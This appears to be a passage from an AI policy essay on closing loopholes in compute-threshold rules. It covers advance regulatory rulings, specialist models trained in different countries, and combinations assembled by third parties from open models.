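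Before paying to train its planned models, a developer could ask the regulator for an advance ruling, like the clearances in tax law, on whether they count as linked. The developer would state the planned compute for each model, name the owners, list any agreements with other companies and describe the product. The regulator would have to answer within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and would be bound by its answer as long as the facts stayed the same.

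Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission's premerger notification office answer companies' questions about whether a deal must be reported, and they publish many of the answers with names removed. AI developers could learn from similar published rulings, though the regulator would also have to remove technical secrets.

A ruling made before training can settle whether models are linked and how much compute to count, but not whether the combination is dangerous, because the models can't be tested yet. The developer would get a provisional answer and could try to rebut the presumption after training. Rulings should also expire, perhaps after two years, or sooner if the developer adds another model or substantially more training.

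Some developers would use the system to find the rule's limits by submitting one variation after another. The regulator could limit this by accepting only real projects that a senior manager has signed off on. It would still need enough engineers to answer on time, or developers would stop asking.

### Models in different countries

Companies could train the four specialists in the United States, Singapore, Britain and France and sell the combined product in all of them. Each government would then see at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training on its own territory. But a rule can depend on where the product is sold instead of where it was trained. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and a clause against splitting could similarly place the duties on the company that operates the product in a given market. That company would have to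 obtain the compute figures from its foreign suppliers or leave the market.

A regulator would struggle to verify those figures. It cannot inspect a data centre abroad without the other country's consent, and the supplier may object that local law forbids sharing records. Seferis and Fist see getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate as the main obstacle to their scheme, because sharing customer totals is comparatively easy technically. They suggest that cloud providers could begin exchanging information voluntarily. Governments could also accept one another's audits, so a developer would not have to open its records to four regulators.

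This would work for companies that want to sell openly, but it would do little about a government that trained models in secret. *The Closing Window* notes that states may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, and an aggregation clause in a domestic law cannot force them to allow inspections.

### Companies that never agreed

The clause in the last section does not cover a router that an outsider builds from models whose developers never agreed to work together. Penalising the developers for a combination they did not plan would be unfair, and a cloud provider adding up training jobs by customer would have no reason to count theirs together.

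If the product turned out to be dangerous, a regulator with the power to designate groups could still act against the company that runs it. The regulator could test the product, impose the duties on that company from then on, and warn the developers. A developer that kept supplying its model after the warning would know of the risk, and a law could require it to restrict that use. American export controls already make a supplier's duties depend on what it knows about how the customer will use its chips.

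None of this helps if the models are open and the router is a free program that people run on their own computers. A government then has no operator to regulate and no supply to cut off. It could only try to prevent the release of the most dangerous component, such as a biology model, and to do that it would have to judge the component by what others could do with it.
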